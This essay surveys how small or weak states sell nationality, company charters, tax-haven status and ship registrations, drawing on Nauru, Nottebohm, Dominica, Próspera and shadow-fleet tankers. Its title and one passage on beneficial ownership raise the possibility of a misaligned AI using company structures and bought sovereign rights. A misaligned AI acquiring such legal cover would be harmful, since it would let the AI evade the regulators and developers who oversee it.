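# Weak states selling sovereign rights to outside buyers, and whether an AI could be one of them

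## What a state can sell, and why other states honour the sale

Some governments raise money by selling foreigners things that only a state can grant. The best-known example is nationality, and others are ship registrations, company charters, internet domains, claims to satellite orbits and zones with their own laws. The legal power to grant each of these is a sovereign prerogative, and a state that sells or leases one is a seller state. In August 2025 Nauru, a Pacific island republic of about 11,000 people, announced that the first buyers under its new citizenship scheme were a German family living in Dubai who had recently sold their business. According to RNZ's *Nauru grants first citizenship through investment scheme* (2025), the price is US$105,000 and the process takes up to four months. Edward Clark, who runs the programme, said the family wanted a "plan B".

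The British Home Office complained in its *Explanatory memorandum to the statement of changes in the Immigration Rules* (2025) that buyers do not need to have lived in Nauru or to have any other tie to it. Most of what they gain lies outside the island, because a second passport changes how other governments treat its holder. How much it changes depends on the nationality the buyer already has. Germans already cross most borders easily, so for this family the purchase was insurance. A month later the programme announced, in AAP's *History made as stateless person granted Nauruan citizenship under innovative new program* (2025), that it had naturalised a stateless person, though the press release also contradicts itself by calling the person a "Kuwaiti national". For a stateless buyer, the purchase provides a nationality, which no private party can grant.

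### Why a grant made in one capital counts in another

Until December 2025, British rules let nationals of Nauru visit with an electronic travel authorisation instead of a visa, and left it to Nauru to decide who its nationals were. Other prerogatives work in the same way, with one state granting a status and other states deciding what legal effect to give it. A port inspector starts from a ship's certificate of registry (ships have their own nationality rules), and a court in one country will usually treat a company chartered in another as a legal person that can own things and sue.

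The International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case (second phase)* (1955) is the classic statement of the rule for nationality, which is that every sovereign state settles by its own legislation how people acquire its nationality. The Court explained that demographic conditions differ so much between countries that governments had never managed to agree on common rules. A 1930 convention had already required states to recognise one another's nationality laws, but only so far as those laws fitted international custom and generally recognised principles. Most legal arguments about selling citizenship are about that condition.

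### Recognition without control

Governments extend this deference to states, so it matters what counts as one. Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, distinguished two kinds of statehood. Empirical statehood is the ability to govern a territory and its people. Juridical statehood, or juridical sovereignty, is legal recognition as a state by other states. Max Weber's test for a state is whether its government holds a monopoly of force in its own territory. By Jackson and Rosberg's account, Uganda, Ethiopia, Chad and Angola all failed that test in 1981 but remained states. Transkei, a "homeland" that apartheid South Africa had set up, functioned as well as some recognised African countries, but only South Africa recognised it, so border officers in other countries had no reason to accept its passports. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, was by contrast a full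 member of international society.

A government can therefore lose territory in a war and keep its power to grant sovereign rights. Jackson and Rosberg cite the jurist Ian Brownlie's view that once a state exists, civil strife, invasion or natural disaster does not affect its legal personality. Registering a ship or naturalising a foreigner takes an official, a register and a stamp, and none of these has to be in the lost province, or even in the country. The rebels who hold the province cannot sell the same rights, because foreign governments do not treat their stamp as a state's. Biafra and Katanga each held substantial territory for extended periods, but neither won general recognition. (Eritrea and South Sudan have since become states, but with the consent of the governments they left.) A buyer has a harder problem where two rival governments both claim to act for the same state, because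 the value of the grant then depends on whether other countries recognise the government that signed it.

*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty: control over movement across borders, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. Krasner calls these a "basket of goods", and a state can hold some without the others. Zaire, later Congo, had little effective authority at home in the 1990s but kept its recognition throughout. The trade in prerogatives depends on recognition. It can also reduce a state's freedom from outside authority, because a recognised state may contract away part of its power inside its own borders. This is how a privately run zone becomes legally possible. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*, Krasner finds that political leaders have usually, though not always, reserved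 recognition for juridically independent states.

### The Nottebohm case and the genuine link

Friedrich Nottebohm was a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala for 34 years. In October 1939, about a month after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. Liechtenstein's law required three years' residence, but the authorities waived this without recording a reason. Nottebohm agreed to pay 25,000 Swiss francs to the commune of Mauren, 12,500 to the state and a tax of 1,000 a year. He swore the oath of allegiance eleven days after applying. In December, Guatemala's consul general in Zurich stamped a visa in his new passport. Officials in Guatemala then amended his entry in the register of foreigners, and he went back to running the family firm.

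Nottebohm was removed from Guatemala in 1943 under wartime measures. Liechtenstein later sued Guatemala over his detention, expulsion and the seizure of his property, but the International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1955 by eleven votes to three. The court held that nationality rests on a real social tie, "a genuine connection of existence, interests and sentiments", and that Nottebohm's connections with Liechtenstein were "extremely tenuous". It found that he had wanted to exchange a belligerent state's nationality for a neutral one's, and that Guatemala had no duty to recognise a nationality granted in such circumstances. Lawyers use the term "genuine link" for what was missing, a real connection between a state and the person or ship to which it gives its nationality.

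The visa and the register entry did not help him. The Court reasoned that they concerned the control of foreigners inside Guatemala and had led to no dealings between the two governments. The nationality he bought got him across the border in 1940, but it was not enough when he needed his new state to defend him.

The ruling's reach is disputed. The judges declined to decide whether the naturalisation was valid under Liechtenstein's own law. They decided only whether Liechtenstein could bring a claim on Nottebohm's behalf against Guatemala. Spiro (2019), in *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'*, calls the wider doctrine a "jurisprudential illusion". He argues that a genuine link has never been a general rule of international law and that later tribunals have made little use of it. His publisher is an industry body for the sale of residence and citizenship, but the text of the judgment supports a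 narrow reading and does not oblige any state to reject a bought passport.

A state that dislikes a sale can restrict entry for everyone with that nationality, which is easier than refusing to recognise the buyers as nationals. On 9 December 2025 the UK imposed a visa requirement on Nauru without the customary 21 days' notice. The Home Office objected that the buyers had no relationship with the country, which resembles the reasoning in Nottebohm. But it did not deny that the buyers were Nauruans. It made Nauruan nationality less useful in Britain, for the islanders as well as the buyers. The loss to the islanders was small, because Nauruans had made fewer than 50 visits to the UK in the previous year.

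### What the fees are worth to a small state

A government can sell nationality without giving up land or depleting a stock. It pays for background checks, paperwork and sometimes a sales agent. Nauru's programme pays an authorised agent $25,000 for each accepted client, which leaves about $80,000 of the $105,000 list price before other costs. Clark's team has hoped for some 500 successful applications in time, worth $43 million or almost a fifth of government revenue, according to TerraDaily. That is about $3,900 per resident, while in a country of 60 million people the same money would come to 72 cents each. Tuoi Tre News' *Pacific microstate sells first passports to fund climate action* reported that the scheme had approved six applications in its first half-year, far short of the target.

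Dominica, in the Caribbean, has a mature business selling citizenship. The IMF's *Dominica 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts the sales at US$229.7 million in 2025. That was 30.9% of the country's GDP, which was 2,010 million Eastern Caribbean dollars, or about US$744 million at the fixed rate of 2.70. In a $3 trillion economy, a little smaller than France's, the same receipts would be less than 0.01% of GDP, too little for any finance minister to start a dispute with neighbouring countries over. In the 2024/25 budget year, Dominica collected more non-tax revenue, most of it from these sales, than tax revenue.

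Granting one more citizenship costs the state almost nothing, but the programme as a whole puts at risk the reputation on which every sale and the other citizens' travel depend. Income can also fall fast. The IMF's *St. Kitts and Nevis* (2026) describes a windfall between 2021 and 2023 that fed a significant rise in current spending, then a sharp decline in sales from 2024. In a forecast finished in May 2026, IMF staff expected Dominica's receipts to shrink to about $137 million by 2028. In June the European Union asked Antigua and Barbuda to end its sales by June 2028 or risk losing visa-free travel, and Antigua's government understood the request to cover the other Eastern Caribbean sellers too, according to SKNVibes' *EU Reportedly Urges Caribbean CBI States to End Programmes* (2026). St Kitts and Nevis has since agreed to stop by 1 January 2030, its prime minister's office announced in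 SKNVibes' *Saint Kitts and Nevis secures 2030 wind-down* (2026). The Rio Times' *Dominica Defends Passport Sales Amid EU Push* (2026) reported that Dominica was still defending the income in November and seeking its own deal.

### Small, poor, war-damaged, badly governed

"Weak state" covers four conditions that give a government different reasons to sell. Nauru is tiny but not poor. Howes (2026), in *Nauru's remarkable recent economic success*, reports that the World Bank has again classed it as a high-income country since 2020, and that unemployment fell from 23% in 2011 to 5% in 2021. More than 60% of GDP now comes from abroad, chiefly from fishing licences, aid and the centre where Australia processes asylum seekers. Howes adds that this mix, unlike Nauru's earlier passport sales, does not attract the "opprobrium of major powers". That seems generous, since he was writing seven months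 after the British visa decision, though he does not count the new passport scheme among the main sources of income.

A poor country with a large population, by contrast, needs money badly, but passport fees would barely show in its budget. A poor country can still be orderly. Jackson and Rosberg rated Malawi's administration among the more effective in Africa. War damage matters because a government that has lost ports or provinces may still issue documents with full legal effect but have few means of supervising what the holders do with them.

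Bad government changes who gets the money. Jackson and Rosberg cite an estimate that Zaire's ruling elite misappropriated as much as 60% of the national budget each year. Where that is normal, the size of the treasury no longer indicates the motive for selling, because a fee too small to matter to the state can matter a great deal to the official who approves the sale. The conditions sometimes overlap. Zaire was a large country that was poor, badly run and twice invaded. Dominica is small and heavily indebted, but at peace.

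### Sale, lease, delegation and forgery

Citizenship is the clearest case of a sale, because the buyer pays and becomes a national, normally for life. In a lease, the state keeps the right and charges for its use, as Nauru does with fishing licences and, more loosely, with the Australian centre. Anguilla similarly earns income from the .ai internet domain. The difference matters when trouble starts, because a seller has already been paid but a lessor can still lose future rent.

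Nauru delegated both the design and the casework of its citizenship scheme to a private firm, though the grant of citizenship is still Nauru's in law. The Home Office found from New Zealand's company register that a citizenship marketing agency owned all of the firm's shares. The same agency could submit applicants and earn the $25,000 fee when they succeeded. British officials saw "at the very least a clear appearance of a conflict of interest" and concluded that the arrangement undermined any assurance the firm gave about its checks. Clark rejected this, and in IMI Daily's *Nauru Defends Citizenship Program Following UK Visa Restriction* he describes independent audits and several layers of due diligence. Both accounts could be accurate, because the officials object to the incentives and Clark describes the procedures.

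A forger prints a passport or registry certificate in the name of a state that has granted nothing, and the document works until somebody asks the state. The equivalent at sea is a false flag, a ship's claim to a nationality that the named state never gave or has withdrawn. The issuing government will confirm a bought document, and much of the price is for that confirmation. Some cases are less clear, such as a genuine document sold by an official who had no authority to sell it. Even Nottebohm's file held a typed application with the commune's name and the sums added by hand, and a sheet that was blank except for the prince's signature. Guatemala alleged fraud, and the Court disposed of the case without ruling on the allegation.

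### Four questions about any purchase

The value of a bought right depends on whether the seller knows who is buying, whether other states honour the purchase, whether the seller can take it back, and whether a stronger state can cancel it. TerraDaily reported that Nauruan officials sold citizenship in 2003 to members of al-Qaeda, who were later arrested in Asia. Under Nauru's new scheme, one applicant withdrew after checks turned up "adverse findings". Guatemala recognised Nottebohm's Liechtenstein nationality at its consulate but refused to recognise it in court. Liechtenstein's law of 1934 let the government withdraw a nationality within five years if the applicant had not met the requirements, and at any time for fraud. Britain could not revoke Nauruan citizenship, but it ended visa-free visits for Nauruans in an afternoon.

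Nationality as the Court described it presupposes a human being with interests and sentiments, but a company charter, a ship's registration or an internet domain does not, and a company can hold all three. Officials who want to know who the buyer is then have to look for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. That search would be harder to finish if the company took its decisions from an AI system. This leaves open whether any state would sell to such a company, and how much the purchase would help a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

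## Two opposed views of states selling legal rights

People argued over whether states should sell legal rights long before Nauru's present passport scheme. Most of that argument has been about tax havens, which are countries or territories that use very low taxes and other rules to attract foreign money. A haven sells foreigners a legal address, usually a company or trust under its own law, and earns registration and licence fees and sometimes a little tax. Economists have studied havens much more closely than passports or ship flags, so most of the numbers in the dispute are about havens.

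### The case for selling

Most countries have farmland, forests or mines, but a small island usually has little of any of these. Baldacchino (2006), in *Managing the hinterland beyond*, argues that such an island has to treat the rest of the world as its hinterland and look abroad for capital, security, markets and higher education. He thinks economists who call these islands vulnerable, or their growth artificial, are wrong to judge them as if they were closed economies, because a small island that closed itself off could not survive.

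He describes two ways of getting income from abroad. The better-known one is called MIRAB, for migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Islanders work overseas and send money home, and foreign aid helps to pay for government jobs. The alternative is to actively use the power to write rules, as Luxembourg and Liechtenstein have done in banking and Iceland in fisheries. On this view, a government that sells company charters is earning its own income instead of waiting for aid.

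Baldacchino and Milne (2000), in *Lessons from the Political Economy of Small Islands*, call this power the "gift of jurisdiction", and many islands have it without being independent, including the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, reports that a Cayman trust costs $500 to register and $500 a year to keep, and that financial licence fees brought in 33% of the territory's tax revenue in 2020. Vlcek (2018), in *Islands as offshore financial centres*, says that this kind of business takes no customers from local firms. Baldacchino and Bertram (2007) say that everybody can see where an island's special rules stop, and that its government can credibly promise to keep its ambitions small. That may be one reason larger neighbours have tolerated so many of these places.

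Rich countries also take part in this trade. Palan's *History of tax havens* cites Vincent Belotsky, an American tax official who observed in the 1980s that the United States fitted the usual definition of a tax haven because it charged foreigners no tax on the interest from their American bank deposits. When the European Commission looked for special tax regimes among its member states in the late 1990s, it found 206. Palan is a political economist and one of the best-known critics of the trade, so his admission is more useful to its defenders.

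Economists also argue that a small country should not tax foreign investors, even if it cares only about its own residents. Dharmapala (2023) sets out the argument in *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens*. Investors can earn the going rate of return elsewhere, so they will stay only if someone else bears the tax, which in practice means lower local wages. The government would do better to tax those wages directly. Running an income tax also has a large fixed cost, which may not be worth paying for a few thousand taxpayers. A country with a personal income tax needs a corporate one as well, to stop people from hiding their earnings inside companies, but a country with no personal income tax doesn't need one for that purpose. Of 19 countries and territories without a corporate income tax between 2004 and 2013, 13 had no personal income tax either. Some havens may therefore have adopted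 a zero rate without aiming to take other countries' tax revenue, although Dharmapala grants that their governments could presumably foresee who would be attracted by it.

The economist Paul Romer made a more ambitious case in a 2009 TED talk, "Why the world needs charter cities". A charter city is a zone with its own laws and administration. Romer proposed that a poor country set aside empty land and let a richer, better-governed country run a charter city there, roughly as Britain had run Hong Kong. The host country would gain growth rather than a fee. Brimen and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE*. Bad institutions keep countries poor, but the people who profit from them block reform, and an empty site has no such people on it. The reform is tried in a city because a village would be too small to make a difference, while a national reform is hard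 to pass and gives individuals no say in whether they live under it. People can choose whether to move to a new city.

Erick Brimen founded the company behind Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán, and all his co-authors have ties to the company. Próspera is a ZEDE, a type of self-governing economic zone that Honduras created in 2013. Brimen and his co-authors accept Romer's diagnosis but reject the foreign government in his plan, which they think comes uncomfortably close to neocolonialism. They also doubt that rules made for Singapore, a crowded financial port, would suit rural Honduras. Próspera's company instead negotiated the rules with a Honduran oversight committee, and every resident signs a contract accepting them. This deals with the objection to a foreign government but raises another, because a company answers to its shareholders, while a foreign government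 would at least have answered to voters somewhere.

### The case against

In *The Offshore World*, Palan argues that states have discovered they can use their right to write law as a commercial asset, and that doing so undermines the legitimacy of the nation-state. A parliament can claim obedience largely because it is supposed to legislate for the people it governs, but offshore law is written for foreigners, most of whom will never live under the government that wrote it. Palan defines a haven as a jurisdiction that deliberately makes laws to ease the dealings of people who live elsewhere, regulates those dealings lightly or not at all, and usually offers secrecy so that nobody can connect a transaction with the person behind it.

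The cost then falls on people who have no say. Suppose a mining company moves its profits on paper from Zambia to a Caribbean island. Zambians lose the tax revenue, but they cannot vote out the Caribbean government whose law made the move possible. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, Palan put tax avoidance and evasion by individuals at between $800 billion and $1 trillion a year, which he called a conservative estimate. He also held that havens were the largest single drain on developing economies. However, he had no reliable figure for companies, and the figures for individuals depend on guesses about hidden money.

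Bank secrecy protects thieves as well as tax evaders. Switzerland's banking law of 1934 made it a crime for anyone, including the Swiss and foreign governments, to enquire into a bank's secrets, whether the customer had stolen the money or failed to declare it. According to Palan, tax havens are the main route for laundered money leaving developing countries.

The historian Quinn Slobodian extends the criticism from tax to territory in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023). The book examines special legal zones and the free-market radicals who hoped that enough such zones would let capital escape democratic government entirely. Its cases include Hong Kong, Singapore, Dubai, Honduras and Ciskei, a South African "homeland" like Transkei. Slobodian and Romer draw opposite lessons from Hong Kong: Romer saw a place where good rules had made people rich, whereas Slobodian stresses that its admirers also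 liked that residents could not vote the rules away.

Defenders reply that people choose a zone by moving there, and can leave. Critics answer that the zone's neighbours and the rest of the country never made that choice. More data would not settle whether a right to leave can substitute for a right to vote.

### Palan's account of how the trade began

Palan (2002), in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, argues that tax havens grew out of attempts by lawyers and officials to fit separate national legal systems to a single world market. He argues that the tax rises after the Second World War had little to do with it, although high taxes are the obvious explanation.

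By the late nineteenth century, the argument goes, each state claimed the sole right to make law inside its borders, while companies and investors were working across many borders. Somebody had to decide whose law applied to, for example, a firm with shareholders in London and land in Egypt. Lawyers and officials left national law as it was and gave each company or transaction a legal location, which did not have to be where the activity took place. Governments could then charge for a legal location, because assigning one required only paperwork.

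In Palan's history, the pieces appeared one at a time, often for unrelated reasons. In the 1880s New Jersey badly needed money. A New York corporate lawyer named Dill persuaded the governor to raise it by taxing companies headquartered in the state, which attracted them with liberal incorporation laws. Delaware set out to copy this success in 1898, again with New York lawyers helping to draft the act. The poor Swiss canton of Zug brought the technique to Europe in the 1920s.

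In *Egyptian Delta Land and Investment Co. v. Todd* (1929), British judges decided that a company registered in London but with no activities in the United Kingdom owed no British tax. The rule applied throughout the Empire, and Bermuda, the Bahamas and later the Cayman Islands built businesses on it. Switzerland enacted bank secrecy in 1934, through a bill that legislators had begun in order to protect Swiss banks after a run of bank failures in Austria and Germany.

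In 1957 the Bank of England seems to have accepted that a loan arranged by a London bank between two foreigners had not taken place in the United Kingdom for regulatory purposes. No other country's regulator had authority over it either. A very large unregulated market in money, the Euromarket, grew up in London on that basis. Palan thinks the Euromarket did more than the taxes of the 1960s to turn scattered havens into a connected system. Most small states became havens later. Norfolk Island became the first in the Pacific in 1966, and Vanuatu, Nauru, Tonga, Samoa and others followed by copying the laws of the leading havens.

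Americans, British judges and Swiss legislators invented most of what the small islands sell, which weakens the case for blaming the islands. The dates also support Palan's main point, because taxes that rose after 1945 cannot have produced legal devices from 1898, 1929 and 1934.

They could still explain why so many places adopted those devices later, and Laffitte has tested this. He recorded when each of 48 havens passed its offshore laws. He estimated outside demand for each place's services from the average tax level in other countries, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. Havens might themselves affect foreign taxes, so he used only the part of those taxes he could predict from changes in democracy and in the ideology of national leaders. A rise of one standard deviation in demand raised a very small country's probability of becoming a haven by 97%. The effect was weaker in larger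 countries and disappeared for those a quarter of the way up the size ranking. So Palan seems right about how a legal location became something to sell, but taxes abroad considerably affected when small countries began selling it.

Laffitte also finds that independence from Britain led former colonies to pass more offshore laws. Historians disagree about how far British officials had encouraged offshore business before independence. Dharmapala, who reviews the dispute, reports that about three-fifths of havens are former British colonies, compared with about a quarter of other countries. But he warns that these figures do not show a deliberate policy. In a recent study of the archives, Sævold found that officials improvised from one territory to the next.

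### Do buyers prefer desperate sellers?

Eden and Kudrle wrote that countries become tax havens from some mixture of "opportunism, desperation and luck". Many people similarly assume that buyers of sovereign rights look for a government too poor or too corrupt to refuse them. Two economists tested this assumption for tax havens and got a surprising result.

In *Which countries become tax havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) compared the quality of government in tax havens and in the rest of the world. From a standard list of 41 havens, they used those for which they had data. They measured quality by averaging five World Bank scores, for political voice, stability, effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. They left out a sixth, for regulation, because some of the surveys behind it asked about taxes. On this scale, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of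 one, havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

Havens also tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have better governments, so the raw gap proves little. Dharmapala and Hines used a probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and held constant income, population, region, membership of the United Nations, access to the sea and distance from the main sources of capital. Better-governed places were still more likely to be havens. For a typical country of under a million people, moving from Brazil's governance score (about 0) to Portugal's (about 1) raised the probability of being a haven from 26% to 61%. That much-quoted result comes from only 56 small countries and territories and is borderline statistically significant. The statistical evidence for the same pattern is stronger across all 208 places.

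They explain this by treating a low tax rate as a promise that investors believe only from a government likely to keep it. They split 55 countries into better- and worse-governed halves and compared the assets American firms held there. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with 6 to 7% more American-owned assets. In the other half, tax rates made no measurable difference. A badly run country that cut its taxes would thus give up revenue and get little investment in return. Dainoff, in *Outlaw Heaven*, similarly finds that havens succeed because stability and good government make them attractive partners for international banks and law firms.

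The study cannot show whether good government or haven status came first. Nearly all the havens had been havens since at least the early 1980s, so the study could not compare them before and after they became havens, and income from the business may have paid for better government. A score for bureaucratic efficiency from the early 1980s does predict which countries were havens in 2004, but a score for political stability from the same years does not. Dharmapala and Hines also left out Liberia, a haven since long before its civil war, because they could not tell whether its government before or after the collapse was the relevant one. When it was included with its current score, it was a clear outlier. Liberia's case suggests that a seller can keep its customers after its government collapses, at least for a time.

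*Why Is Elvis on Burkina Faso Postage Stamps?* (Slemrod, 2008) groups tax havens with two other ways of making money from statehood, money laundering, which is criminal, and what Slemrod calls stamp pandering, which is harmless. In stamp pandering, a foreign agency designs stamps of Elvis or the X-Men and markets them to collectors, and most of the stamps never reach the country whose name they carry. Collectors pay for them because a state issued them. As Slemrod observes, "I could issue stamps, but no one would buy them".

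He finds that small countries are more likely to be havens and to pander to stamp collectors. So are better-governed countries and, once he allows for other differences, poorer ones. The quality of government made no difference for money laundering. He takes the income result as some support for the idea that governments sell sovereignty when they have trouble raising revenue in other ways. Dharmapala and Hines found no clear effect of income in their own regressions, so the role of poverty remains uncertain. An earlier draft also covered flags of convenience, the ship registers open to foreign owners for a fee. Salon's *Elvis lives! (On Burkina Faso postage stamps)* (2007) reported that countries with such registers overlapped considerably with the havens and the money launderers, but not significantly with the 44 stamp-sellers.

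These results count against the idea that buyers prefer desperate sellers. A company that plans to keep a subsidiary for twenty years does not want a government that may rewrite the law within a year. Even money launderers showed no preference for bad government, although those data record which countries the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had accused of helping launderers, which may not match where the laundering took place. Slemrod suggests that a government also needs some competence to run such a business, which would help to explain why more of the poorest states don't do it. Of the four conditions that "weak state" can cover, smallness is clearly associated with selling, poverty perhaps is, and bad government is not.

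Neither study covered passports, special zones or internet domains, but the reasoning about promises probably applies to any purchase that has to last. A buyer who needs a document for one voyage or border crossing has much less reason to care what the government will be like in ten years.

A badly governed seller can also try to gain credibility through foreign treaties, as Honduras did. Brimen and colleagues write that the drafters of the ZEDE law knew the country's reputation for corruption and set out to protect the zones from the Honduran Congress. Congress would need a two-thirds vote to change the law, and investors could then invoke treaties with the United States, Kuwait and Central American countries. Congress still voted to repeal the law in 2022.

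### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Defenders believe that these sales benefit the seller's own people. In *Do Tax Havens Flourish?*, Hines found that income per head in havens grew by 3.3% a year between 1982 and 1999, against 1.4% for the world. Those places might have grown quickly anyway, so Laffitte compared each new haven with similar countries that had not become one. The new havens grew 3.4 percentage points faster a year for a decade and ended up about 40% richer per head. A haven's GDP can include foreign profits that bring residents little benefit, but Laffitte also found that the economies moved out of farming, which suggests a real change. Latecomers may do worse. Palan quotes the political scientist Jason Sharman, who judged that Pacific havens competed so fiercely that the business often yielded "only the thinnest of margins".

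Critics believe that outsiders bear the cost of these sales. Laffitte's evidence partly supports them, though the losses fall somewhat differently from how Palan described. On average, countries near havens had no significant loss of GDP or total tax revenue. Their governments made up for lost taxes on capital by taxing labour more heavily. This suggests that the losers are people who live on wages and cannot move their income abroad, though particular poor countries could still have suffered serious losses that the average doesn't show.

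The two sides also expect different things from competition between legal systems. Romer and Próspera's founders hope that governments will copy good rules from one another. Laffitte finds that tax havens do copy their neighbours, especially when a law is easy to adopt, but they have copied laws on bank secrecy, tax-exempt trusts and the like. Charter cities are too few and too new to test in the same way.

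Finally, they disagree about how much of the trade depends on secrecy. Palan considers the lack of transparency the central problem and wants rules that would let investigators trace assets to their ultimate owners. Dharmapala answers that multinational companies mostly use havens lawfully and publicly, and that only individual tax evaders need to hide. He thinks this kind of evasion may be largely over, since an American law of 2010 and a later international standard have led banks in many havens to report foreigners' accounts to tax authorities in their home countries. However, those reports cover only financial accounts, so a port inspector can't use them to find out who owns a ship.

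## Ship registries: does the flag state know whose ships it flags?

A ship's flag shows which country has registered it. Under Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state decides which ships may have its nationality. Article 92 puts a ship on the high seas under the jurisdiction of its flag state alone, so a foreign navy that wants to stop a Liberian-flagged tanker in mid-ocean normally needs Liberia's consent. In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, which includes surveying them and investigating accidents. Article 110 lets any warship board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality.

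The flag matters less in port, where local inspectors can check any foreign ship. Operators with something to hide therefore tend to keep their tankers out of other countries' ports and transfer the oil at sea.

Shipowners have bought foreign flags for a century. In *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes that American ships moved to Panama's register in the 1920s to keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Open registries, or flags of convenience, now hold more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (2025). Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands alone have over 40%. Other governments honour these flags, and world trade would suffer if they stopped.

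### The Saiga judgment

Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but doesn't define the term. In 1956, a year after the Nottebohm judgment, the United Nations' International Law Commission proposed making the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. Two years later, a diplomatic conference dropped that wording and kept only the phrase "genuine link".

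The case of the M/V Saiga tested the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Guinea arrested the tanker, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in 1997, and Saint Vincent sued. Guinea argued that Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator, so there was no genuine link and Guinea need not recognise the flag. Guatemala had won with a similar argument against Liechtenstein, but Guinea lost. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and does not give other states grounds for challenging a registration. A government that suspects lax control can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate.

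The Saiga's provisional certificate had expired some weeks before the arrest. The Tribunal still treated the ship as Vincentian, partly because Saint Vincent had consistently acted as its flag state. So a real government's backing can count for more than an up-to-date certificate, and someone relying on a forged certificate would lack that backing.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the question should be whether small states are willing to control their ships, rather than whether they are able to, which was the focus of the old argument. He proposes letting other states disregard the flag of a government that knowingly shelters ships evading sanctions, even where the registration is valid, but concedes that unwillingness would be hard to prove. For now, a valid flag from a careless state gives a ship the same formal protection as one from Norway.

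### How a ship gets its flag

No treaty in force sets out how a state must register a ship. Governments agreed on one in 1986, but it needs 40 members to take effect and only 15 had joined by March 2020, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) describes good practice, but many registries do less than the guidelines recommend.

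The owner, usually a company, applies to the registry, to a consulate or to an authorised agent. Officials should then establish who owns the ship from incorporation papers, lists of directors and shareholders, and passports, "or beneficial ownership information". The "or" makes beneficial ownership information optional, so a registry could have a complete file on the company that owns a ship and still not know which human being controls the company.

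Officials then check the ship itself. Merchant vessels above a certain size have an IMO number that stays with them for life, whatever their name or flag. Officials check that this number matches the ship's builder, year of construction and tonnage, and its record of earlier flags and owners. They ask the previous registry for proof that it has removed the ship, since no ship may have two flags at once. They screen the owner, manager and lenders against sanctions lists. They also ask for proof of insurance and a certificate from a classification society, a private body that inspects hulls and machinery.

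The registry can then issue a certificate, sometimes a provisional one that lets the ship sail before it has been removed from its old register. The ship also gets a new radio identity number, whose first three digits indicate its country. It transmits this number through its automatic identification system (AIS), which other ships and coastguards use to follow traffic. Most people who look up a passing tanker's flag are therefore relying on what the tanker itself broadcasts.

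### Registries run from abroad

All of this work can be done abroad, and governments often pay a company to do it there. Liberia's registry has operated from the United States since Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state, helped found it in 1948. Its present operator, LISCR, has its office in Dulles, Virginia, according to the address on its *LEG 113 Meeting Summary*.

When civil war reached Monrovia in 1990, an American company was running Liberia's ship register from overseas. Shipowners kept paying their fees, and the company kept sending Liberia's share to the internationally recognised government. For part of the war that government controlled little more than the capital, and it depended heavily on the ship money. Charles Taylor's rebels held most of the countryside and exported its timber and rubber, but they could not sell the right to fly Liberia's flag. Taylor got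 control of the registry income only by winning the presidency in 1997. His government later brought in LISCR, which took over the register in 2000. In 2001, UN investigators reported that some registry payments had gone, at Liberian officials' request, towards arms deliveries that broke a UN embargo.

This may explain why Liberia was such a poor fit for Dharmapala and Hines's finding that havens tend to be well governed. A shipowner dealt with an office in America, under American courts, and had little reason to care who controlled the road out of Monrovia. The company that ran the registry knew the fleet, but Liberia's ministers knew almost nothing about it beyond the money it brought in.

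An outsourced registry can still be responsible, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho counts those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands among the responsible ones. They rely on offices in shipping centres, good classification societies and the threat of removing ships from the register, all of which a small state can manage without a navy.

Gabon shows how the same arrangement can go wrong. In 2018 it authorised Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to run its register. RUSI reports that Gabon quickly accepted tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, after Liberia removed them. By 2024 no register was growing faster by tonnage. Britain and the European Union have since sanctioned Intershipping. A contractor that earns more by accepting more ships has the same conflict of interest that British officials saw in Nauru's passport agency. The government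 can hardly claim ignorance for long, because dozens of old tankers arriving at once are easy to notice. Comoros did react, by revoking its private operators' authority and issuing every certificate centrally.

### From flag to flag, and then to forgery

A registry can expel a ship, but it can't stop another registry from accepting it, often within days. Much of this re-registration now involves the shadow fleet, the old ships with obscure owners that carry oil for Russia, Iran and others despite sanctions. *Q2 2026 Top 9 Maritime Risks* (2026), by the commercial maritime data company Windward, puts the fleet at more than 2,180 vessels, half of them under sanctions.

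*Flags of Deceit* (Brunila 2026) examines the recorded flags of 797 sanctioned ships in Russia's shadow fleet. The median ship had three past flags. The Marshall Islands, Malta and Liberia had lost many of these ships, while Russia, Sierra Leone and Cameroon had gained many. Panama was also still gaining them. The records don't give the order or dates of the changes, and the study doesn't compare these ships with ordinary ones. Three past flags may not be unusual for a 21-year-old tanker, so the study is better evidence of which registries the ships moved to than of how quickly they changed flags.

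When one registry tightens its rules, ships move to another. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019, and in August 2025 it closed its register to tankers over 15 years old. According to gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility*, operators turned to Gambia until it struck off 72 vessels for fraudulent certificates and suspended new registrations. Only 13 registries belong to the compact that lets members warn one another about such ships.

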